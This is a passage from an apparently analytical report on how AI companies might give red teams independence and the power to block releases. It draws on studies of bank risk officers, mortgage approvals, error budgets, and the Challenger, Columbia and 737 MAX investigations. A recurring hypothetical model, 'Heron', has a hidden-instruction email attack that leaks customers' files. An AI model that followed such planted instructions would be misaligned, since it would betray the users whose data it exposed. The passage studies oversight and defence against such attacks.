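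Evidence from a credit rating agency is more encouraging about separating assessors from the business side of the same company. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of how one agency assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of debt. The agency wanted to sell ratings, but its internal surveillance team still judged these securities more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team did, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Analysts were not randomly assigned to the teams, so the surveillance team may have had other advantages, such as different information or skills.

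### Risk officers at banks

A bank's chief risk officer is in a similar position to the head of a red team. The officer is paid to warn colleagues about risks that are making the bank money, and the 2007–2008 financial crisis let researchers see which banks had taken too many.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied reporting lines directly. Their data covered 85 large American banks, whose shares lost 26% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. After allowing for size, capital and other differences, returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks whose risk officer reported to the board than at the rest, and about 28 points lower at banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. Giving the risk officer a seat among the top executives made no significant difference.

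These effects are very large, but the risk officer reported to the board at only seven banks and to the chief executive at only six, so one or two lucky or unlucky banks could have changed the estimates substantially. Aebi and colleagues used reporting lines from 2006, so the crisis cannot have caused them, but a cautious board might both insist on hearing from the risk officer and avoid bad mortgages. Because they measured returns to shareholders, we cannot tell from their results whether risk officers who reported to the board gave franker warnings, or whether anyone listened.

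Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, followed 72 bank holding companies that held 78% of the assets in the American banking system. They rated the strength of each company's risk management with an index of six measures. Four concerned the risk officer, such as whether the company had one and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two covered the experience and activity of the board committee that oversaw risk. The index measures the standing of risk management within the company but not whom the risk officer reported to.

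Companies that scored higher before the crisis had smaller share losses on their worst trading days. Ellul and Yerramilli measured these losses as tail risk, the average loss on a company's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. In 2007 and 2008, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11% lower tail risk. From 1995 to 2010, the difference was between 5% and 13%, depending on the method. They used several statistical techniques to test whether a company's changing appetite for risk explained both its score and its losses, and concluded that it was probably part of the explanation but could not be all of it.

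The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later allowed a better test of cause and effect. It required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer who reported directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, studied 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it.

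Neither comparison showed that the committees or the risk officers reduced risk, and one gave weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased it. Bank risk did fall after the law passed, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not attribute the fall to the new committees and officers.

Banks that take few risks may also be the ones that choose to give risk officers high rank and good pay. That would explain both the correlations from the crisis and why imposing a risk officer on a reluctant bank had no measurable effect. Consistent with this, Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with heavy losses on their worst days in 1998, when Russia's financial crisis hit markets, had weaker risk management in the following years and did not strengthen it more than other banks did.

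But the null result does not show that reporting lines are unimportant. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from public filings whether a risk officer really reported to both the chief executive and the committee, so they counted any bank that had an executive with "risk" in the job title. They therefore tested the effect of having the post, which a bank can fill without giving its holder any influence. If a law required every AI company to have an independent red team, some companies might similarly rename a team they already had.

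### From factories and banks to AI red teams

None of these studies observed people testing AI models, and some match a red team's situation more closely than others. The Gujarat trial is most relevant to outside contractors, because AI companies choose and pay them much as the plants chose and paid their auditors. An AI company could copy most of the trial's new system by having someone outside the product chain pick the contractor, set the fee in advance and pay a second firm to repeat some of the work.

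The repeat checks would be harder to interpret for red teams than they were in Gujarat. There, a college measured the same chimney with the same method, typically ten days after the auditor, so a large gap between the readings was suspicious. A second red team can replay an attack that the first team reported, which is a good check on exaggeration. But if the second team finds a flaw that the first team missed, it may only have been more inventive. A bonus for accuracy could therefore reward skill or luck more than honesty.

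The improvement would probably be smaller, too. Auditors in Gujarat were selling reports for less than the cost of doing the work, and the regulator had largely stopped relying on them. A salaried red teamer who enjoys breaking models already has much more reason to test properly. But as with those auditors, the people whose work she tests may have a say in her next job.

The bank studies are less directly relevant to red teams. A risk officer oversees thousands of decisions over years, whereas a red team tests one model for a few weeks, and a bank's share price depends on much more than whether its risk officer spoke frankly. The studies are mainly useful as a caution about interpreting AI companies' own safety records. If a company with an independent red team releases safer models than its rivals, the red team may be the reason, or the company may have been more careful to begin with.

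A company could get more direct evidence from its own testers by planting known flaws in several test versions of a model and leaving others alone. It would randomly assign half its red teams to send their findings to the product manager and half to an executive outside the product chain, with the same scope, access, time and pay for every team. The share of planted flaws that reached the decision-maker would replace the invented 80% and 30% in the example above, and alarms about the untouched versions would give a rough false-alarm rate. Unlike the Gujarat trial, this would isolate the effect of who receives the findings. A second round could change who sets the testers' pay.

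Such an experiment would measure whether reports were honest, but not whether anybody acted on them. In Gujarat, the worst polluters reduced their pollution because they knew the regulator could cut off their electricity and that it used this power. Plants slightly over the limit also got more honest reports, but mostly carried on as before.

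## How does the power to block a release work?

A red team's warning changes a launch only if somebody has to act on it. A company can give the head of its red team anything from a right to be heard to a veto that nobody can reverse.

### From advice to a final veto

| Form | What the head of the red team can do | How the release can still go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommend against launching | The launch executive disagrees |
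| Right to escalate | Take the dispute to the launch executive's superior | The superior disagrees, or answers too late |
| Temporary hold | Stop the launch for a fixed period | The period ends |
| Required sign-off | Withhold her signature until the release meets stated conditions | The release meets them |
| Veto with override | Refuse the release on her own judgement | A named superior overrules her |
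| Final veto | Refuse the release on her own judgement | She changes her mind |

The head of Heron's red team could only advise. The company followed her advice, but she would have had no recourse if the launch executive had ignored her memo.

A temporary hold suits a finding that is still uncertain. When a tester first saw Heron's email attack, nobody knew whether it was a fluke. A one-week hold would have given her time to reproduce it without anyone having to declare the model unsafe. A hold's weakness is that the product team can wait for it to end.

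A final veto protects the public from a reckless chief executive, but it also means nobody can overrule a tester who is wrong. Even so, a company's board can still change the rule or replace the person who holds the veto. Only a law can prevent the board from doing this, as the law does for new medicines.

The best evidence that this kind of power changes outcomes comes from mortgages. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied about 76,000 applications to a large European bank between 2008 and 2011. The bank paid its loan officers by the volume they lent and its risk managers a fixed salary. Loan officers could approve safer applications alone, but riskier ones needed approval from a risk manager, whose decision was final. The bank's computer identified the riskier applications by credit rating and by the size of the loan relative to the property's value. In May 2009 the bank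 began requiring a risk manager's approval for more applications.

Berg compared loans on either side of the line beyond which a risk manager had to approve them, and similar loans before and after the bank moved that line. Requiring approval cut defaults by more than half. After the change, among loans worth 90% to 100% of the property's value, 4.36% defaulted within two years in the worst rating class that loan officers could still approve alone. In the next class down, where applicants had poorer ratings but needed a risk manager's approval, only 2.54% did.

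Risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw, so refusals alone could explain the drop only if they chose their refusals well. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 risky loans would default if all were approved. If risk managers refuse 200 and only 16 of the other 800 default, the remaining 24 must have been among the 200 refused, a rate of 12%. That is possible, but loan officers may also have sent in better applications because they knew somebody would check. In slides for a 2014 talk, Berg compared risk managers to the devil's advocate, the Catholic official who argued against proposed saints. According to the slides, his presence discouraged bad proposals, so the Church rarely rejected candidates.

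The risk managers in Berg's study decided on each loan, which may be why they reduced defaults while the risk officers required by the Dodd-Frank Act had no measurable effect. But Berg compared loan officers who decided alone with risk managers who had the final say, so we can't tell whether good advice alone would have worked as well. A risk manager also sees many similar loans, while a red team may see only a few major releases a year.

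### Ships unless stopped, or held until signed

Every release rule has a default, which is what happens when nobody acts. If Heron ships unless someone stops it, the head of the red team has to make her case before 20 April and interrupt a launch that the sales team has already promised to customers. If Heron does not ship until she signs, the product manager has to ask for her approval.

The default also determines who loses when testing is unfinished. If the model ships unless someone blocks it, a product manager benefits from handing over the unfiltered version late, because the testers find less before the deadline. If the model can't ship without a signature, a late handover delays the manager's own launch, so he has a reason to hand it over on the first day.

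Rocket launches need a positive decision to proceed. The US regulation *Flight commit criteria* requires launch operators to identify each condition that must be met before flight. *Apollo Experience Report* (Keyser, 1974) describes a similar practice during NASA's Apollo missions. At each "go/no-go" point, controllers decided whether to commit the spacecraft and crew to the next, usually more dangerous, phase. A "go" meant that controllers had checked both and were confident of proceeding, not just that they had heard no objection.

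A company can require the red team's approval for a release but reverse that rule in the small print, for example by treating five days' silence as approval. Approval can also become routine. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which found that financial firms' change boards approved over 90% of the major technology changes they reviewed. Some boards rejected none in 2019, and the regulator questioned whether the boards were an effective check. But a high approval rate doesn't prove that a check is ineffective. The risk managers in Berg's study approved 80% of applications, and defaults still fell sharply. It would be more useful to know how often product teams fixed something to get approval.

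### Who pays for a mistake

Suppose a flaw gives a release a 2% chance of causing $5 billion of harm, an expected harm of $100 million. Delaying the release four weeks to remove the flaw would cost $40 million. Someone weighing all the costs would hold the release, because the delay saves $60 million on average.

The product head bears the whole cost of the delay but only a tenth of the harm, most of which falls on customers and strangers. His share of the expected harm is $10 million and the delay would cost him $40 million, so he ships. A tester whom the company judges only on harm holds the release. That is the right decision here, but she would also hold it if the chance of harm were 0.1%. The expected harm would then be only $5 million, so the delay would cost $35 million more than it saved.

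| Chance of harm | Expected harm | Weighing all costs | Product head | Tester judged only on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5 million | Ship | Ship | Hold |
| 2% | $100 million | Hold | Ship | Hold |
| 10% | $500 million | Hold | Hold | Hold |

Delaying the release is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 0.8%. The product head delays it only when the chance is above 8%, while the tester delays it at any chance above zero.

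Giving this tester a final veto could be worse than giving her no power. Suppose nine of ten launches each have a 0.1% chance of harm and the tenth has a 2% chance. The product head ships all ten, at an expected cost of $145 million. The tester holds all ten, at a cost of $400 million. The best policy is to hold only the riskiest, at an expected cost of $85 million. With these figures, her veto does better than the product head's judgement only if more than about 37% of launches carry the higher risk.

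The chief executive may not weigh all the harm either. If lawsuits and lost customers would cost the company less than 40% of the total harm, a chief executive who considers only the company's money also ships the model with the 2% risk.

In practice the 2% chance is a judgement, and the product head has a reason to argue for 0.5%. Expected cost can also be the same for a small chance of disaster and a certain, smaller loss, though many people would pay extra to avoid the disaster.

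### Designing an override

A veto with an override lets the tester stop a dangerous launch and lets someone else reverse her decision if she is too cautious. This works only if overriding her is harder than ignoring her written advice.

The person who can override a block should be senior to both the red team and the product team. If the executive responsible for the product launch can override it, the red team's veto is only advice. The company should name this person and a deputy before testing starts. Keyser warns that on a space mission, failing to act because nobody had settled who had authority could be as disastrous as acting wrongly.

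Whoever overrides a block should explain in writing what the red team found, why the company should release anyway, what limits apply and when to review the decision. This is a form of risk acceptance, which security teams already use. The explanation might take an hour to write, but a chief executive who has to sign a statement that one attack in fifty still leaks a customer's files may decide to wait another week.

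The board should hear about an override before the release if possible. Directors who are told later can still see how often overrides happen, but they can't act in time if the company has already published the model for anyone to download.

Under these rules, a chief executive who doesn't want to sign an override may be tempted to press the head of the red team to withdraw her objection, which would leave no override to record. The board should therefore also hear about withdrawn objections and severity ratings lowered after the testers set them.

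A red team's leader also needs protection from retaliation. Many workers have a legal right to refuse dangerous work, but *Occupational Health Hazards* reports that those affiliated with unions use it most. Temporary and contract workers may be reluctant to refuse because they fear retribution or losing future work, according to *Considering Work Arrangement as an "Exposure" in Occupational Health Research and Practice*. A red team's leader may need even more security before she speaks up, because she is mostly protecting strangers rather than herself. If dismissing her requires the board's consent, the chief executive can't fire her alone, but could still shrink her team the following year.

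### Thresholds fixed before testing

If both teams agree on what would stop the launch before they see any results, they will have less to argue about at the end. Medical research suggests how much deciding in advance can matter. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large, publicly funded American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

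Researchers publicly registered the main outcome in advance for all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones. Other things may also have changed around 2000, such as the supply of promising new drugs. But 12 of the 25 later trials found a benefit on some other measure of heart health, and without registration their researchers could have presented that as the main result.

Registering a clinical trial is less useful if researchers can change its primary outcome afterwards. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* links such changes to reports of a statistically significant result.

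For Heron, the two teams might have agreed in February to drop the email feature if any hidden-instruction attack leaked a file more than once in 1,000 attempts. They would also have needed to agree on how much to test, because it takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed even once if it works once in 1,000 attempts.

Google uses a threshold of this kind to settle disputes between its developers and the reliability engineers who keep its services running. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains the method, called an error budget. Product managers decide how reliable a service must be, and a monitoring system measures how reliable it is. Developers can release new versions as long as failures stay within the permitted amount. Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018) describes a game that must handle 99.9% of requests correctly. If it receives a million requests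 in four weeks, it can fail on 1,000 of them. If it fails on more, the team halts all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service recovers, and the chief technology officer settles any disagreement.

According to Google, the error budget "removes the politics from negotiations" between developers and reliability engineers. Developers begin to police themselves because they don't want to use up the budget and stall their own launch. Google adds that this works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop launches.

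This method would be harder for red teams to use to remove the politics. A computer can count failed requests, but the number of flaws a red team finds depends on its skill and time. People can also argue about how serious each flaw is. Google's product managers also set the target, and a team that is struggling to launch may loosen it. An AI company could treat any loosening after testing starts as an override that requires the same written reasons and notice to the board.

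Thresholds also miss problems that nobody foresaw. Keyser estimates that Apollo's planners had prepared a response to about 80% of the problems that arose in flight. They rehearsed their rules in simulations and changed the ones that failed. Before Apollo 11, for example, flight controllers wanted to require continuous data from the lunar module during its descent. After the simulations, they settled for enough data to make each go/no-go decision. Under the final rule, the crew would abort the landing if the data stopped before a late point in the descent, and would land if it stopped after that.

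It is reasonable to change a rule after a rehearsal, but not after an unwelcome result. But a red team's job is to find surprises, so many of its findings may fall outside any list agreed in advance. The head of the team therefore needs some discretion, at least the power to hold a release temporarily.

### Can outside testers block without political pressure?

Moving testers out of the product reporting line removes the product manager's power over their careers, but the chief executive may still set their budget and may have promised investors the same launch date.

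Each veto also reduces engineers' goodwill toward the red team. A red team leader who has blocked two launches this year will hesitate to block a third, even if it is the most dangerous, because she needs the engineers' help to test the next model.

Industrial workers have similar trouble using a formal right to stop work. For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied gas industry. They found that whether workers stopped an unsafe job depended on social and technical circumstances as well as their willingness, and that formal authority to stop needed support from the surrounding workplace.

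Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, report on three months of observation at a water company. Repair crews often stopped jobs, usually by handing them to another crew. They found this easy when they could see it as the best way to get the job done, and they didn't see it as a safety decision. Havinga and colleagues suggest giving crews other ways to complete a job, and doubt that stop-work policies and assertiveness training are the best support.

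The head of a red team would likewise find it easier to say "launch without email" than "don't launch". Heron could launch without email because the flaw was in that one feature. If the danger is in the model itself, she may have no such alternative.

A required signature and a threshold fixed in advance both reduce the goodwill a person loses by blocking a release, because the product team is then disputing a rule it accepted earlier. Most of the remaining pressure comes from the people higher up who can change the rule.

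### Objections to giving testers a veto

One objection is that testers will block too much, as the tester in the cost example does. Berg's bank limited this through an unwritten understanding that risk managers would accept a certain share of applications. A red team that sees four releases a year could not safely follow a quota, because three of the four might be dangerous. The company could instead judge its testers on the needless delays they cause as well as the harm they miss, or let them hold releases for a fixed total number of weeks each year before they need a superior's agreement.

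A second worry is that approvals create bottlenecks. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from a research programme on software delivery, reports that approval by outsiders slowed teams down, with no evidence that it reduced failures. Teams waiting for approval tend to save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches. This is good evidence against requiring the red team's signature for every adjustment to Heron. It is weaker evidence about a new model's first release, because developers can often reverse a routine software change quickly but cannot take back dangerous instructions a model has already given out. DORA still sees a role for senior boards in weighing speed to market against business risk. A company could sort releases as Berg's bank sorted loans, leaving routine changes to colleagues' review and sending new capabilities to the red team.

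Product teams may also feel less responsible for safety once someone else has to approve the release. At the bank Berg studied, people blamed excessive defaults on "a failure of risk management" and not on the loan officers who proposed the loans. Berg also cites experiments by Falk and Kosfeld in which people put in less effort when they felt controlled. Defaults at the bank fell anyway, so if its loan officers did become careless, the checks more than made up for it. An AI company can reduce the problem by keeping the launch executive answerable for the product's failures even after the red team has approved the release.

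Concealment is harder to deal with, because people who fear a reviewer learn to avoid review. Google's *Introduction* to its reliability work describes developers who respond to launch reviews by having fewer "launches" and more "flag flips", switching on features that are already in the software. They also split products up so that fewer features need review. Berg accounted for a similar risk at the bank, where loan officers could alter an application's figures to avoid a risk manager. He repeated his analysis using the figures they first entered, and the effect remained.

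A product engineer who finds a flaw might also keep quiet about it. Companies can discourage this by giving engineers credit for flaws they report early. They can also give the red team its own access to the code, so that it can find flaws the engineers don't report.

The power to block a release also depends on which changes the company's rule covers. Suppose Heron has launched without email, and in May the product team decides to turn it on and calls the change a settings update. If the rule covers only new models, nobody has to ask the red team. If it covers any change that gives a model new tools or access to new data, the product manager needs the signature first.

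## What did NASA and Boeing learn about safety staff under schedule pressure?

NASA already had launch reviews, required signatures and written flight conditions when it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. By the time it lost Columbia in 2003, it also had a safety office that reported to the head of the agency. Boeing had employees with a formal duty to the aviation regulator when two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. Official investigators documented all three cases in unusual detail, including who warned whom and what happened to the warnings.

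### Challenger

A shuttle launch needed approval at four levels. Contractors certified their hardware to project managers at NASA's centres, who certified it to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Johnson Space Center in Texas. Jesse Moore, an associate administrator at headquarters, conducted the final review. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, supplied the solid rocket boosters and answered to Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama.

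The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that the head of reliability and quality assurance at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center reported to the director who oversaw shuttle hardware development. NASA's chief engineer had overall responsibility for safety and a staff of 20. One staff member spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

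Rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the booster joints. Since 1982 NASA had listed the main joints among the parts that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Inspectors found damage to the rings in these joints only once in the first nine flights, but on more than half of the missions from the tenth flight on. In 1985, after gas damaged both rings in a booster's nozzle joint, Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar to flying. He could also waive it, and did so for six launches in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew the constraint existed.

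On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F for the launch the next morning. On the earlier flight with the coldest O-rings, the rings had been at 53°F and soot had blown past the first one. That evening 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a teleconference, where Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

NASA's managers objected. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, and said it might force NASA to wait until April. The engineers' case was not overwhelming, because soot had also passed a ring on a flight launched at 75°F, and Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest for a delay, admitted that he could not quantify the danger.

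Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and talked for thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague repeated their objections. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision without the engineers. When Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching, a NASA manager asked whether anybody disagreed, and nobody spoke.

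Lund later told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol normally had to show that its hardware was ready to fly. That night, he said, its staff had instead tried to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that they could not have proved this, because five of the joints held even on the flight that killed the crew.

Hardy's promise had in effect given Thiokol a veto, but Thiokol's managers gave it up under pressure. NASA therefore never formally overrode its contractor, and senior officials had no override to review. Mulloy telephoned Aldrich around 11:30 that night about bad weather facing the booster recovery ships. He didn't mention the O-rings because he thought managers at his own level had settled the matter. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director all testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objections,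 and the launch director said he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him.

Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. But one might not have known enough to help, since the safety staff had missed the trend in O-ring damage. The engineers who understood the danger worked for the company that built the boosters. An independent safety officer could have helped most after the call, by taking Boisjoly's objection to Aldrich without needing Mulloy's agreement.

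The Rogers Commission recommended that NASA create a safety office independent of its programmes, with a head who would report directly to the agency's administrator and have direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office and appointed George Rodney, from the aerospace company Martin Marietta, to lead it.

### Columbia

The new office had the reporting line the commission wanted but not the authority or the money. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the office's head set policy and gave advice, while the safety staff at NASA's centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they checked. The shuttle programme decided how much safety support to buy. One manager at Johnson held four safety roles for the centre, the programme and headquarters, and was expected to assess his own activities independently.

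Foam insulation had often broken off the shuttle's external fuel tank during launch. As the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recounts in its chapter *Decision Making at NASA*, the original design requirements forbade this because the shuttle's heat shield was so fragile. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers gave the event a lower classification than earlier losses from the same part of the tank, and let the deadline for a fix slip until after Columbia's next flight.

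On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds into that flight, foam struck Columbia's left wing. Bob Page, who led the group that studied launch photographs, asked the shuttle manager Wayne Hale to look into getting pictures of the wing from secret military equipment (NASA, 2011). This was the first of three requests for images, and the investigators counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to an excerpt from their report in Spaceflight Now.

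Programme managers cancelled the first request for pictures of the shuttle and apologised to the Defense Department for not using the proper channels. When the engineers assessing the damage made their own request, managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" but didn't explain how. These engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger before they could get the pictures that might prove it, which is why the board compared their position with that of Thiokol's engineers.

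Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, said that she never received a formal request and that her team never discussed one in its meetings (Harwood, 2003, *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish*). This is compatible with the board's account, since the engineers had asked through their own department. Ham was also due to manage launch integration for the next shuttle mission, which the board considered a conflict of interest because a long investigation of the foam could have delayed that launch.

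Meanwhile, engineers estimated the damage using a model designed for debris hundreds of times smaller. They briefed a lower-level manager for 40 minutes, but the mission management team got a three-minute version that left out the main uncertainties. This time safety staff were present but largely silent. The board attributed this partly to a lack of money for their own analysis, which meant they could either accept the programme's conclusions or argue with people who had more information. Columbia broke up on 1 February as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

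Pictures of the damage might not have saved Columbia's crew. Managers told the accident investigation board that they could have done nothing about the damage anyway, but they had reached that view without studying the question.

### What a technical authority would own

The board concluded that NASA needed more than a stronger safety office. It recommended a technical authority, an office outside the programme that owns the technical requirements and alone can waive them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the schedule or for costs. Its main powers would have covered decisions that the programme had been making for itself:

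| Power of the technical authority | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| Set technical standards and be the only office that can waive them | Mulloy repeatedly waived a launch constraint that he had imposed |
| Decide what counts as an anomaly | The programme downgraded the foam strike of October 2002 |
| Own the hazard reports and analyse trends | Staff treated O-ring damage and foam strikes as separate incidents |
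| Verify independently that a shuttle is ready to launch | Launch reviews relied on the programme's own analysis |

Waivers had become routine by 2003. Of the shuttle's 4,222 listed hazards in the most critical categories, 3,233 had waivers, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Warwick quoted Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

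A safety office that can veto a launch may still have to apply the programme's own definition of danger. If a technical authority had owned the severity scale for Heron, the product manager would have had to request a waiver instead of arguing the email leak's rating down to "moderate", and the request would have left a record.

The board expected resistance inside NASA. A follow-up review for the agency, *Organizational Structure*, found that NASA's safety and engineering organisations lacked authority and independence. NASA set up an independent technical authority under its chief engineer, who delegated decisions to named specialists called technical warrant holders. In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA replaced this system with one based in the engineering departments of its centres. It now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, and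 a formal process for taking disagreements as high as the administrator.

The later arrangement keeps the authority close to people who understand the hardware. But it relies on centre directors, who want programmes to bring work to their centres, so it is less independent of the programmes than the board proposed. In observations published by SpaceRef, some of the reviewers who monitored NASA's return to flight argued that NASA's leaders had concentrated on the board's individual recommendations and missed chances to deal with the dysfunctional behaviour behind both accidents.

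The new system soon faced a disagreement. Before the shuttle Discovery flew in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declared themselves "no-go" because foam might still come off the tank. Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery's safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but he had heard the objection and took responsibility for overruling it, neither of which had happened with the person who made the Challenger decision.

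Boeing's Starliner capsule is a more mixed example. It carried two astronauts to the space station in June 2024, and several of its thrusters failed on the way. Boeing argued that the capsule could safely bring them home. Some NASA engineers doubted it, and in August NASA decided to return Starliner empty, which meant a much longer stay for the crew. The capsule landed without serious trouble, so the caution may have been unnecessary, but nobody could have known that in advance.

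NASA was much more critical of itself in its investigation, published in February 2026. It classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Jared Isaacman, the administrator, said that the most troubling failures were in leadership and decision-making, and that arguments over how to bring the crew home had led to unprofessional conduct. The dissenters therefore seem to have reached the people deciding, and probably influenced them, but they also seem to have suffered personally for it, which could discourage others from dissenting.

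### Boeing's employees and the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every detail of a new airliner, so it authorises some manufacturers' employees to do some of this work on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees had to represent the FAA's interests while Boeing paid them, managed them and decided their promotions. They had technical knowledge and formal authority, but little of the managerial or financial independence described earlier.

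Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus. It wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if that training proved necessary. The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether this made the aircraft vulnerable if the sensor failed. Boeing kept the design, and false readings from one sensor triggered MCAS in two crashes that killed 346 people.

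An investigation by the House transportation committee's majority staff, published in September 2020, found several cases in which Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had failed to alert it to possible safety problems. The staff also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, in which 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

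The survey covered only those who chose to answer, and those who perceived pressure did not necessarily approve anything unsafe. But Boeing ran it two years before the first crash, so hindsight can't have influenced the replies. The second figure may be more worrying, because a company that relies on people to report pressure will underestimate it if many are afraid to report it.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act kept delegation but banned supervisors from interfering with employees doing the FAA's work and set civil penalties for violations. It also required the FAA to approve new members of these units, protected their right to contact FAA staff directly, and extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees.

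An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings. A ban on interference is hard to enforce when the retaliation is a disappointing pay rise, because a manager can give many other plausible reasons for it.

Pressure continued in at least one case, according to the FAA. In September 2025 it proposed $3.1 million in penalties against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. One allegation was that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a member to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the aircraft did not meet the standards. It is somewhat encouraging that the FAA found out and acted. Later that month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing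 some of the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors. It had already renewed Boeing's wider authorisation for three years from June 2025, so the arrangement continues through 2026, with the unit's members still on Boeing's payroll.

### Did culture matter more than reporting lines?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offers a different explanation for the shuttle accidents, which she calls the normalization of deviance. In her account, people gradually grow used to a defect each time it fails to cause a disaster, until flying with it seems normal. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her 1996 book on that accident, she looked beyond schedule pressure to how knowledge was scattered within NASA and how staff minimised or explained away unwelcome test results.

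The O-rings fit this account well. The joint was supposed to keep all gas away from the rings. When gas reached them and the shuttle still landed safely, engineers concluded that the design could tolerate some damage, and they treated each worse case that ended safely as evidence of a larger safety margin. Even Boisjoly had been comfortable with flying the shuttle in normal temperatures. He held that view without being pressured, and moving him to another department would not have changed it.

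Columbia is even stronger evidence for Vaughan. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found documents showing growing alarm among engineers before Challenger, but no similar documents about foam before Columbia. A better reporting line would not have helped in those years, because there was hardly any warning to report. NASA had reorganised its safety staff after 1986, yet it later accepted another known defect in much the same way.

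But that reorganisation was a poor test of independence, since the programmes kept control of most of the money. The board drew heavily on Vaughan's ideas about culture, but it thought structure mattered too. It argued that a safety organisation with its own analysts might have noticed the trends and challenged the habit of accepting them. When engineers did become alarmed, on the eve of Challenger's launch and during Columbia's last flight, the reporting lines mattered a great deal, because the engineers' concerns got no further than managers who had a schedule to keep.

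Vaughan's account fits the 737 MAX less well. MCAS was new on that aircraft, so Boeing had no long run of harmless failures to get used to. Commercial pressure and the weak position of the employees acting for the FAA explain that case better.

All of this evidence comes from disasters. Commissions don't spend months investigating launches that went ahead over an engineer's objection and ended safely, so we don't know how often similar warnings were wrong. The investigations are good evidence of how a warning can get lost, but not of how many launches a more powerful safety office would have delayed unnecessarily.

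An independent red team could also come to accept a known flaw. If Heron's successors kept leaking a file in one attack out of fifty, and five releases passed without a customer complaining, the testers might start to call the leak "known behaviour" and give it a lower rating each time, even without pressure from the product manager. To notice the problem, they would have to compare each release with the original requirement rather than with the previous release, as NASA could have done with a rule that the tank must not shed foam.

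## How do nuclear plants, submarines, medicines and weapons testing protect the power to stop?

At NASA and Boeing, people whose job was to raise safety problems depended on managers who had schedules to meet. The rules for American nuclear plants, Navy submarines, medicines and weapons are meant to prevent this in different ways, and some have held up better than others.

### Nuclear plants

Anyone building or running a nuclear plant in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the licence requires a quality assurance programme. Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal energy regulations has set the rules for these programmes since 1970. Its 18 criteria cover all work, from design to repairs, on equipment that prevents or limits accidents that could endanger the public.

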